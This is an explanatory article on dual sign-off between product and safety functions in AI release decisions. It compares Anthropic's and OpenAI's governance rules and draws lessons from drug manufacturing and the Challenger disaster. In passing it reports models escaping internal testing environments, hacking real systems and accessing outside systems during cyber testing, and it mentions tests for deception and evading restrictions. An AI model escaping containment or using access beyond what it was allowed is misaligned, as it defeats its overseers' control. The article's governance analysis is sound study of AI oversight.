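# Dual sign-off between engineering and safety functions in AI release decisions

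## Why release decisions are divided between two functions

When an AI developer finishes a new model, someone has to decide whether to release it. The company usually has a launch date in mind, its competitors may be about to release models of their own, and the safety tests have given mixed results. Dual sign-off is a rule that allows a release only when two named people, the signatories, have both approved it. One comes from the product side, meaning the engineering, research and commercial staff whose success depends on shipping the model. The other comes from a safety function, whose staff assess the model's risks and safeguards and are not responsible for shipping it.

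Bloomberg Businessweek reported that in mid-February 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, learned in a Slack message that senior members of his safety team were worried about the company's next model. They feared that without the right safeguards, people could use it to help create biological weapons. Anthropic was days away from releasing the model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its rivals were hurrying out their own. A warning like this is serious but uncertain, and the outcome depends a good deal on who has the authority to act on it.

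### From finished model to launch

Companies name the steps differently, but most releases follow much the same order. Researchers and engineers train the model and choose a version to ship, called the release candidate. An evaluation team then tests it. Capability tests measure the worst things the model could help someone do, such as making a pathogen or breaking into a computer network. Behaviour tests measure what it tends to do unprompted, such as deceiving users or working around restrictions. The evaluation team may belong to the research organisation or to the safety function, and outsiders sometimes take part. Anthropic has given the testing organisations METR and SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture "employee-like access" to its models, as Johnson reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

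The testers compare their results with the company's capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which its policy calls for stronger protection. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR compared twelve developers' policies and found such thresholds in nine.

Safeguards come next, though work on them usually overlaps with the testing. Engineers train the model to refuse dangerous requests, build classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers for misuse) and limit who can use the riskier features. The risk that remains after these safeguards is called the residual risk. If the classifiers stop 98 of every 100 requests for help with a nerve agent, the residual risk is the harm that could result from the other two.

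After the evaluation team writes up the tests and the engineers write up the safeguards, whoever has the authority to decide weighs both against the case for shipping. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that some rules, including European ones, also require companies to give their reasons for going ahead. Besides a plain yes or no, the decision can be to release to fewer customers or to hold, which means not releasing yet or not in the form proposed.

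After approval, the product side often launches in stages, first to employees, then to selected customers and then to everyone. A monitoring team watches for misuse and for failures that the tests missed, and its findings can reopen the decision. Most companies' written policies contain little about this monitoring. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of the same twelve developers, scores their published policies against a list of risk-management practices. Nine of the twelve scored 10% or less for monitoring new kinds of risk after launch.

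The same review helps explain why a person needs to make the decision. None of the twelve developers had set a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a ceiling of 1% on successful jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat the safeguards). Most described their capability thresholds in phrases like "meaningful uplift" without saying how much help counts as meaningful. Companies have since revised their policies, but where the wording is that vague, two competent and honest people can reach different decisions from the same results.

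### Who can say no

The idea of splitting a decision like this is much older than AI. Separation of duties means dividing a task so that no one person can both carry it out and approve it. *SoD*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of payroll, where whoever authorises a paycheck should not also be able to prepare it. Software companies apply the same principle to their own code. *G.3.2 Separation of duties* in P-SSCRM, a set of controls for software supply chains, lists stopping contract developers from moving code they wrote into the live system as one application.

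A common reason for separating duties is conflict of interest, where a person stands to gain from a different decision than the one their duty requires. For example, a product lead whose bonus depends on a June launch may have to judge whether an ambiguous test result justifies waiting until August. Even if she is honest, she may find the reassuring interpretation more convincing.

Companies can divide a release decision in several ways. The differences show when the safety function objects.

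| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory review | The safety function recommends and someone else decides | The safety team advises waiting; the chief executive reads the advice and picks the date |
| Joint approval | The release needs two named people to agree | The head of product and the head of safety must both sign the release form |
| Veto | One signatory's refusal is enough to stop the release | The head of safety declines to sign, and the launch does not happen |
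| Override | The release goes ahead against the safety function's recommendation | The safety team advises waiting, and the chief executive launches anyway |

Dual sign-off is joint approval in which one of the two signatures belongs to the safety function. Formally, each signatory has a veto, but the strength of that veto depends on whether someone can override it. Under advisory review, the safety function only makes a recommendation, which can always be overridden. Under joint approval, a refusal can be overridden only if the rules allow someone higher up, such as the chief executive or the board, to do so. A company with no written rule on overrides has not really decided whether it has joint approval or advisory review.

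### Two purposes of a second signature

A second signatory can catch mistakes the first one missed. They can also act as a check on a first signatory whose interests favour one answer. People often treat these purposes as the same, but a process designed for one may do little for the other.

Catching mistakes in an evaluation takes someone who didn't work on it. If the evaluation team ran its biology tests on last week's version of the model, or left the failed runs out of a spreadsheet, any competent colleague who wasn't involved could notice, even one who badly wants the launch to go ahead. That colleague has to look at the underlying records, because a summary from the person who made the mistake will probably repeat it.

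Even when the tests are sound, the results can be ambiguous. In that case, a second engineer from the same team, with the same bonus and launch date, will tend to resolve the doubt the same way as the first. The second signatory therefore needs different incentives and, above all, must be able to refuse approval without being penalized.

The NIST entry makes a version of this distinction by describing two ways to enforce separation of duties. Under a two-person rule, any authorised user can begin an operation and any other authorised user can complete it. The alternative is to define conflicting roles, which no single user may hold together. Both are meant to prevent misuse, but only conflicting roles require the second person to have a different job. Dual sign-off belongs with conflicting roles, because two vice-presidents of engineering would satisfy a two-person rule but still have the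 same conflict of interest.

Independence alone is not enough. A safety signatory who can't be pressured but reads only the product side's slides will not notice if a test was run on the wrong version of the model.

### The three lines model

Banks and many other large companies already describe arrangements of this kind using the three lines model. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) publishes the standard version. The first line is the people who make and deliver the product and manage its risks as part of that work. The second line is risk specialists who support, monitor and challenge the first. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of both for the board. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that the institute reissued the model in July 2026 with its core structure unchanged.

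In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), the policy researcher Jonas Schuett described how an AI developer could adopt the model. He put research and product development in the first line, with responsibility rising from the lead of a single project to the chief technology officer or chief scientific officer. He advised against sharing the top responsibility among several executives because that tends to dilute it. He put the risk management team, under a chief risk officer, and the legal and compliance team in the second line.

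Schuett thought technical safety teams could do second-line work. But he also thought that they rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management, and that companies should arguably avoid giving them the job. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), a later guide that builds on his scheme, includes the technical safety team among those who can form the second line, and suggests that this line report to the board or its risk committee. The later guide seems to fit dual sign-off better, because a signatory who cannot understand the capability tests cannot challenge them, and the people at an AI developer who understand them are likely to work in technical safety.

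The product signatory is plainly in the first line, but the safety signatory is harder to place. Schuett's test for lawyers is whether they hold any decision power. Lawyers who only support the first line, for instance by writing legal opinions, are in the second line, while those who are actually responsible for ensuring compliance can be part of the first. By that test, a safety function whose review is advisory is second line, and a safety signatory who can stop a release has taken on some of the first line's work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* could not establish which line Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties include approving deployment decisions, belongs to.

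The IIA's version allows such a mixture because its lines describe roles, and one person may hold more than one. It also describes second-line roles as "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines. So the safety signatory is best understood as a second-line specialist with one first-line power. In the IIA's account, first-line managers remain responsible for risk even where the law requires an independent second line. The product lead's signature therefore accepts responsibility for the model's risks as well as confirming that it works.

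The model's popularity is weak evidence that it works. Schuett cites a 2015 survey in which 75% of internal audit professionals who knew the model said that their organisation followed it, but he found no good study of whether it reduces risk. He also reviews criticisms of the model, mostly from finance, all of which could apply to dual sign-off. Critics say that second-line staff are too close to the people making the profits, or lack the skill to challenge them. Sharing responsibility can also weaken accountability, because "when there are several people in charge—no one really is", as Schuett quotes from Davies and Zhivitskaya. And second-line staff may not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them.

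AI developers have adopted the model unevenly. In the 2025 review, ten of the twelve developers scored 50% or more for defining how they make go/no-go decisions, but seven scored 10% or less for having anyone whose role is to challenge management.

### Two ways to get it wrong

A company can wrongly release a model or wrongly hold one back. A wrong release mostly harms outsiders, such as the victims of an attack that the model made easier. A wrong hold harms the company, which loses sales and falls behind competitors, and users, who go without a better model.

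Anthropic's announcements of November 2026 show how a developer counts the second cost, that of delay. Amodei wrote of "costly delays", Johnson reported. The company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough, and had limited its own staff's use of another model while it strengthened monitoring. According to Amodei's essay, it had also put off training its next model by at least six weeks, though Johnson described the six weeks as a delay to a release. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage that StanislavKrym reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Investors did not seem to mind, as Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, Nolan reported in *Anthropic hits pause on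 the release of its next AI model* (2026). However, one morning's price for a company that had listed eleven days earlier is weak evidence about the cost of delay.

Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that some staff at both companies fear their unreleased models are too dangerous to release. However, a model still carries risk if it is withheld. Johnson writes that during the summer of 2026, models from several developers escaped their internal testing environments, and some hacked into real systems.

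A wrong release may lead to an incident and an investigation, with a record of who approved it, whereas a wrong hold causes only a delay, and nobody can show that the model would have been harmless. A safety function that is blamed for incidents but not for delays therefore has a reason to prefer holding models back, just as the product side has a reason to prefer releasing them. If the safety function has a veto, a release needs two approvals instead of one, so fewer bad models should get out but more good ones will be delayed. A veto is sensible when a wrong release would do far more damage than a delay, but not for a minor update that could hurt nobody.

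## Who decides on releases at leading AI developers

Most companies that build the largest AI models have published policies on severe risks, and some of these policies include rules on who approves a release. Companies began publishing them voluntarily in September 2023, and twelve had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Lawmakers have since built on them in laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI.

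Anthropic comes closest to dual sign-off, because its chief executive and a safety officer decide together. OpenAI uses advisory review for releases, in which a safety group recommends and the chief executive decides. In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines that give its head of safety a veto, but they cover training runs, not product releases.

### Anthropic: the chief executive and a safety officer

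Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), a staff member responsible for carrying out the policy, make the final decision. This is from version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) approve a Risk Report, which describes what the company's models can do, what safeguards it has, how much risk remains and whether the benefits justify that risk. The company's specialists assess the risks and write the draft. Other staff then look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the RSO receive the report and the comments, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans that depend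 on it can go ahead.

The two signatories then send their decision, the report and the staff comments to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that Anthropic created to keep the company to its public-benefit mission. The comments let directors and trustees see which objections the signatories rejected.

The RSO approves "relevant" development and deployment decisions, proposes changes to the policy, checks major contracts against it, oversees its implementation and resources, makes judgement calls on its meaning, and receives reports of possible breaches. Anthropic has slightly limited this concentration of authority in one person. Staff can take a complaint to at least one executive who does not report to the RSO, and a complaint about the RSO goes to at least one board member.

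Anthropic's policy reads most naturally as requiring joint approval from the chief executive and the RSO, so the RSO can block a release by refusing to sign. But it has no tie-break, which leaves the strength of this dual sign-off unclear. If the chief executive wants to launch and the RSO will not approve, the policy does not specify whether the launch is off, whether the chief executive can go ahead anyway, or whether the dispute goes to the board. It also does not specify who appoints the RSO or who can remove them. If the chief executive can do both, the RSO's refusal may hold only for as long as the chief executive tolerates it.

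The arrangement also differs from the textbook version in who signs for the product side. The chief executive, who is responsible for safety as well as sales, has to approve, but no head of product or engineering does. The RSO approves a document that weighs benefits as well as risks, so they could reasonably sign off on a model they consider quite dangerous because they also think it will do a great deal of good. A company that wants its safety signatory to judge only whether the risk is acceptable would have to put that in writing.

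#### Reports and releases run on different schedules

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each new model, so months may pass between a model's release and the next report. The company therefore publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has already analysed publicly. If it uses a model only internally, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that the model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, such as sabotage by the model itself.

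The steps described above (staff criticism, two approvals and notice to the board) apply to Risk Reports, but the policy sets out no such steps for the shorter analyses. The RSO's general duty to approve "relevant" deployment decisions probably covers these, although Anthropic does not define "relevant". When Anthropic starts using a risky model internally between reports, it must discuss in the next report how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. This check is useful, but it happens after the decision. Developers borrowing from Anthropic's policy should require both signatures for each launch, so that nobody has to work out whether a periodic report covers it.

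#### When the board has to approve

Anthropic might argue for releasing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, despite imperfect safeguards, because a competitor already sells an equally capable model with weaker safeguards and one more would add little danger. Anthropic calls this a marginal risk analysis. If such an argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the report, in addition to the two signatures. The report must also compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of its competitors, explain how the comparison affected the assessment, and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

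The extra approvals make sense because every developer can use the same argument at once. By pointing to each other, they can all end up releasing models that none would have released alone. The weak point is deciding when the argument plays a "major role". The policy does not assign that decision to anyone in particular, so it seems to fall to the RSO, who makes the judgement calls on interpretation. The signatories could therefore keep a release decision to themselves by describing the comparison with competitors as a minor consideration. The board and the trustees would still see the report, but only after the approval.

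#### A looser standard since February 2026

Who signs off on a release matters more than it used to. According to GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy listed the safeguards required at each capability level and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Since version 3.0, of February 2026, Anthropic has instead asked for a strong argument that the risk is low, because it found a fixed list of controls for future models "overly rigid". Outsiders can check the signatories' work against a list fairly easily, but sensible people can disagree about whether an argument is strong enough, which makes the lack of a tie-break a bigger problem.

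Some delays are still nearly automatic. Anthropic commits to delay if it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay lasts until Anthropic has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models are well protected, it commits to match their protections or wait. But Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

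### OpenAI: advice to the chief executive

OpenAI sets out its release rules in two documents. The *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025, is the company's own policy on the most severe risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, of May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of its approach.

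Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a panel of staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards and recommends what to do. Leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the residual risk. Leadership also appoints the group's members and can decide without the group's participation, since the group cannot "filibuster". The board of directors may reverse a decision.

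This review is advisory. The rule against filibusters prevents a few advisers from blocking a launch by never finishing their recommendation, but it also means that leadership need not wait for advice it expects to dislike. If the group asks for two more weeks to repeat a biology test, the chief executive can still launch as scheduled. A company could prevent stalling and still get the advice by requiring the group to state its view by a deadline, even if that view is only "we don't know yet".

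OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, a legal document, sets a condition for release but leaves the decision with the same people as the Preparedness Framework. If a model's residual risk is above acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy it unless additional safeguards reduce the risk sufficiently. The strength of this rule depends on who decides what is acceptable. When the risk is within acceptable levels, the model "may be approved", with no mention of who approves it. For more on how it governs deployment, OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework.

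OpenAI also has a good requirement to document why it considers the risk acceptable, drawing on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations and on outside experts "as available and appropriate". The justification must include foreseeable conditions under which it might no longer hold. For instance, an approval might assume that the model cannot work unsupervised for more than a few hours. If a later update lets it run for days, anyone reading the record can see that the company needs to decide again.

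The two frameworks also define severe harm very differently. The Preparedness Framework counts only harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's newer framework includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A reviewer needs to know which definition the Safety Advisory Group is applying, because a risk of 200 deaths in one incident would count as severe only under the newer framework.

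#### Is the April 2025 version still current?

In August 2026 OpenAI was preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during cyber testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The company considered the original, which it largely wrote in December 2023, out of date for models that can hack on their own. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) also reports the rewrite and links it to evidence that a model called Astra was close to the framework's critical threshold for cyber capabilities.

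On 1 September OpenAI was still using the existing framework. Its *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet that threshold, and linked to the April 2025 update as the framework the company was applying. Anyone relying on the rules above should check whether the new version has come out, and in particular whether the Safety Advisory Group still only advises.

### OpenAI's board committee

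The stronger check on OpenAI's releases is the Safety and Security Committee, which sits outside management. It began in May 2024 with a narrower job. Fortune (2024) reported that it had 90 days to evaluate OpenAI's safety processes and would then make recommendations to the full board. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was a member, so he helped to check his own decisions. The original members also included several senior staff, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

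In September 2024, OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee an independent board committee chaired by Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, and chief executive Sam Altman left it. Company leaders had to brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, and the committee could delay a release until the company addressed the committee's concerns.

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it made commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California that strengthened this power. The committee stayed with the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The committee can require more safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the launch. On safety and security questions, the directors of the for-profit company may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group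 critical of the restructuring, calls safety and security "the narrow domain in which total nonprofit control survived".

The committee can therefore stop a release that the chief executive wants, which the Safety Advisory Group cannot do. But it is not a signatory, because a model launches unless the committee steps in, whereas under dual sign-off a model stays unreleased until the safety signatory approves it. The difference matters most when people are busy or badly informed. If the committee gets a reassuring briefing on Monday for a launch on Wednesday, it will probably do nothing and the launch will go ahead. A signatory who has had only two days with the evidence can delay the launch by not signing yet.

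The power to delay a release is still worth more than the board's power to reverse the decision. OpenAI can limit the damage by withdrawing a model that it runs on its own servers, but it can't undo an attack already carried out with the model's help. If the company had let people download the model, it could not get the copies back.

### Vetoes over training runs

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed a different procedure for an earlier stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, an organised, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries.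 OpenAI described the procedure as "initial guidelines" and said it was still working on a framework to codify them.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese journalist 卜, describes OpenAI's steps for approving a training run. The safety case covers how the company trains the model to behave well, confines it to a test environment and monitors it during training. Once the case is complete, a different member of the team looks for flaws in the argument, independently estimates the risk and sets out both in a dissent report. The training team must respond. The case then goes to a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. Internal oversight bodies, such as the Safety and Security Committee, get access to the safety case, and auditors get enough access to check its claims.

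Two Chinese reports differ on how binding the steps are. 卜's report presents them as requirements. In 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), each reviewer "should" have a veto, which better fits OpenAI's own description of them as guidelines. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI was already putting the recommendations into practice and expected to keep adjusting them. Neither report mentions anyone who could overrule a veto.

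Two of the three reviewers come from research, the side that wants the run to continue. If the three voted by majority, the head of safety could lose every time. With individual vetoes, the head of safety can stop the run even if both of the others want it to continue. That is the main advantage of a veto over a seat on a committee, and it would apply equally to a release.

The dissent report is meant to give senior reviewers written objections from someone who has looked for them. Reviewers rarely have time to go through the raw evidence, and a safety case by the team that wants to train the model will naturally present that evidence favourably. But the report's author is criticising colleagues, and must be able to do so without risking their job. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, said in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its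 own*, that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Wang had co-led the company's safety case programme. All three are parties to the dispute, so their letter is weak evidence about the general mood at OpenAI, but a company that relies on written dissent needs to take the concern seriously.

Under the guidelines, a training run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time. According to eWeek, OpenAI had announced a similar rule in August that gave its safety and research teams 30 minutes to show that a security alert was a false alarm before the process had to halt. Because the default is to stop, a slow or distracted reviewer delays the work instead of letting a potentially unsafe run continue.

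Under OpenAI's published rules, the head of safety can veto a training run but can only advise on whether to release the resulting model. A veto may mean that there is no model to release, but approval of a run does little to show that the finished model is fit for the public. The training safety case covers what the model might do inside the company, while a release decision also depends on what members of the public might do with it. For example, a model could be well contained during training and still give good advice on making nerve agents.

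OpenAI's head of safety, who holds the veto over training, may also manage the people who know most about the dangers. OpenAI denied an August 2026 Financial Times report that it had disbanded its Preparedness team. A spokesperson said that the leaders for cyber, biological and chemical risks and AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety, according to an update to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). If so, the head of safety need not rely on the research side's summary of the dangers.

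### The other large developers

Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI published frameworks in 2025. Those versions contain less about who signs off on releases. Companies revise such documents often, so the details below may have changed.

Under Google DeepMind's framework, a model that has reached a critical capability level can be generally released only after an internal governance body judges its safety case adequate. The company has several councils that could do this, and the framework does not specify which one reviews a given release. At Microsoft, staff send a recommendation to the executives responsible for the company's AI governance programme, who make the final decision or delegate it. This separates the decision from the people who run the product only if those executives have no product responsibilities themselves.

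Meta has a leadership team that can approve a release, ask for more testing or require more safeguards. At Amazon, evaluators report any model that exceeds a danger threshold to the senior vice-president of the team that built it, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Senior leaders must then approve the safeguards before the model is released. This process usefully informs people outside the product team, but it does not give them the power to block a release. xAI's framework provides for "risk owners", who are responsible for reducing particular risks but may have no say in whether a model is released.

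None of these arrangements clearly requires sign-off from both the product side and a safety function with the power to refuse. This is consistent with the 2025 review, in which most developers scored low on whether they give anyone the job of challenging management.

### The main rules compared

The table covers Anthropic and OpenAI, whose rules are the most detailed. The last row covers training guidelines, included because they contain the clearest safety veto.

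| Decision | Who must approve | What the safety function can do | Who appoints the safety side | What the board can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Risk Reports and the plans that depend on them | Chief executive and RSO together | Apparently refuse, but with no tie-break | No rule in the policy | Learns of the decision afterwards; must approve, with the Trust, if marginal risk plays a major role |
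| OpenAI: product releases | Chief executive or a designate | Recommend | Leadership | Reverse a decision; its Safety and Security Committee can delay or halt a release |
| OpenAI: frontier training runs (guidelines) | A research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist | Veto | No rule in published reports | The Safety and Security Committee can see the safety case |

Anthropic requires a safety officer's approval for a release but ordinarily tells its board only afterwards. At OpenAI, a board committee can stop a launch in advance, but safety staff have no formal power over releases.

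### Who can change the rules

A veto in a company policy lasts only until someone changes the policy, and changes are frequent. Anthropic put five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026, according to its public log of revisions (Anthropic, 2026). Most of the changes were small, but some changed who holds which powers. In April, for example, the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the right to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers.

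At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The chief executive therefore cannot remove the requirement for the RSO's approval without the board's agreement. The company must also publish each new version of the policy by the day it takes effect and record what changed.

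OpenAI lets more people propose changes to its Frontier Governance Framework, including the Safety Advisory Group, the heads of several safety teams and executive leadership. Its legal department runs the process. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", and OpenAI publishes its reasons within 30 days. Showing a change to a committee is a weaker check than requiring its approval, although a committee that can halt releases has other ways to influence the decision. A dual sign-off process should require the board's consent to any change in who signs. Otherwise the product side can remove the second signature when no particular model is at stake and nobody is paying much attention.

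### One decider or a safety veto

An advantage of OpenAI's release rules is that they make one person responsible. If a model causes harm, the chief executive cannot claim that someone else approved it. A second signature can dilute responsibility, as Schuett warned. The product lead may read the evaluation less carefully because the safety lead will check it, while the safety lead may assume that the product lead would never propose something reckless. If both sign and the model causes harm, each can blame the other.

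A single decision-maker can also weigh all the considerations together. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. Someone has to consider whether that is right in a given case, and a safety officer whose job is to assess one model's risks may not be the best person to do so. But the argument nearly always favours releasing, and a chief executive with a launch date will find it persuasive. Anthropic responded by requiring more approvals when the argument affects the decision, which suggests that it does not entirely trust a small group of insiders to apply it.

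Dual sign-off can also delay safety improvements. Sometimes the new version of a model is safer because it fixes a weakness that attackers are already using. If a safety signatory holds it back over an unrelated worry, the public keeps using the less safe version. A chief executive who can hear the objection and decide the same afternoon avoids this delay.

The first argument for a veto is that it shifts the burden of proof when people disagree and the evidence is unclear. A safety adviser must convince a chief executive who would rather not hear about a danger, often with only a few days of testing to go on, and the model is released if the adviser fails. A safety signatory with a veto can block the release until the product side shows that the danger is small. This is a more reasonable demand, because the product side built the model and has most of the data.

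A veto can also affect a release long before anyone uses it. A product team that knows the head of safety can stop the launch has good reason to ask months ahead what tests she will want to see. If she can only advise, the team can leave her until last and hope the chief executive is too rushed to act on her advice. Counting refusals is therefore a poor way to judge a veto, because a safety signatory who has never refused may be timid or may have got everything she asked for.

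The arguments for a single decider are good reasons to make someone accountable for each release, but weaker reasons to deny the safety function a veto, because a company can have both. The chief executive can be the only person who may order a release, and can answer for every release that happens, while the safety signatory can only refuse. After an incident, it is still clear who chose to ship. The safety signatory answers for the quality of the review and for any mistaken holds.

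The remaining objection is that the two signatories could deadlock, so developers need a rule made in advance. The simplest rule is that a refusal to sign stands unless a body outside management lifts it, quickly and in writing. Anthropic and OpenAI both have a body that could do this. Anthropic would need to add a sentence saying disputes between its two signatories go to the board or the Trust. OpenAI would need a bigger change, since it would first have to require a safety signature on releases.

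## How medicines, spaceflight and aviation let a second function refuse

AI developers haven't had safety vetoes long enough for anyone to know how well they work when a launch date is close. Drug makers, NASA and aircraft manufacturers have decades of experience with a second function that can refuse to sign off, and official inquiries have reconstructed some of the failures almost hour by hour.

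### Medicines: a legal power to reject

Drug factories make their products in batches, such as half a million tablets from one mixing. US law requires each manufacturer to have a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject every batch, as well as the ingredients, packaging and labels (21 CFR 211.22, *Responsibilities of quality control unit*, eCFR). The unit also has the final say on any procedure or specification that affects a drug's strength, quality or purity, so the production side cannot get a weak batch through by loosening the standard. The unit must have access to adequate laboratories, and it must still approve or reject drugs that another company makes under contract.

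Production staff make the batch and record each step. A laboratory tests samples against a written specification, which might require every tablet to contain between 95% and 105% of the labelled dose. The quality unit then reviews the production and control records, as eCFR's *Production record review* requires, and investigates any unexplained discrepancies before it can approve the batch.

The unit's refusal has the force of law. In the United States, a drug made in breach of the manufacturing rules counts as "adulterated" even if the tablets themselves are fine, and selling it is a crime. A sales director who ships a batch the unit has rejected is therefore breaking the law.

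The European Union puts the duty on a named individual. Every company licensed to manufacture medicines must appoint at least one Qualified Person, whose education, experience and duties EU directives define, as *Will the EU Concept of the QP spread the World?* explains. Under the European Commission's batch release guidelines, *Annex 16* (2015), a batch can join the stock for sale only after staff check how the company made and tested it and the Qualified Person then certifies it. National authorities can suspend a Qualified Person who neglects these duties. An employer can replace one who refuses too many batches, but the replacement needs the same qualifications and takes on the same personal risk.

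No one person could check all of this. According to *The new Annex 16 is coming into Force*, the Qualified Person must see to a few duties personally but can delegate the work behind 21 others and rely on the company's quality systems, provided there is "on-going assurance that this reliance is well founded". By signing, the Qualified Person therefore vouches for the people and systems that produced the evidence as well as for the batch.

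A quality function can fail to stop a bad product even when the law lets it refuse. In 2002 Cheryl Eckard, a quality assurance manager at GlaxoSmithKline, went to the company's factory in Cidra, Puerto Rico, to help fix problems that US inspectors had found. According to her lawsuit, she discovered contamination and different drugs mixed in the same bottles, and urged the company to stop shipping. It kept shipping, and dismissed her in 2003. Seven years later, in 2010, a subsidiary pleaded guilty to distributing adulterated drugs, and GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay $750 million in criminal and civil penalties. The factory's own quality staff had the legal power to reject those batches, but Eckard, who came from outside the factory, could apparently only advise.

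### Challenger: a refusal that managers reversed

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Thiokol's managers reversed that advice before midnight. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

Before a shuttle launch, NASA's contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready, and managers at three higher levels reviewed the certificates. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that none of the paperwork mentioned problems with the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster joints, although hot gas had damaged them on earlier flights. NASA had placed a formal constraint on launching because of the damage, but Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, had waived it six times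 in a row. The managers at the top two levels didn't know the constraint existed.

The forecast for the launch was about 26°F. On the coldest previous flight, the seals had been at 53°F and had leaked more than usual. In a teleconference that began at 8:45 pm, Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended waiting until the seals would be at least that warm. Joe Kilminster, who ran the booster programme at Thiokol and signed its certificates, backed him. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice, so the recommendation was in practice a veto.

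Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk in private, but the break lasted half an hour. Jerald Mason, Thiokol's senior vice-president at the site, said they had to make a management decision. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, explained the evidence again but gave up when they saw they weren't persuading the managers. Mason then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without polling the engineers, and Kilminster returned to the call to recommend a launch.

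The evidence had not changed during that half hour. It was ambiguous because gas had also leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F, and Boisjoly had no figures for how much worse the cold would make it. Normally Thiokol had to show that its boosters were ready, so a gap in the data was a reason to wait. That night, Lund testified, his team tried to prove to NASA that the boosters would fail, but "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." He realised only days later that the roles had been reversed. Nobody had announced the new standard of proof, which was implicit in NASA's questions. That is a good reason to put the standard in writing before anyone is arguing about a particular launch.

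Thiokol had given the power to refuse to people who also had to keep the customer happy. As head of engineering, Lund was responsible for the technical judgement, but he was also a company executive, and NASA was a major customer. The commission concluded that Thiokol's management changed its position to accommodate NASA.

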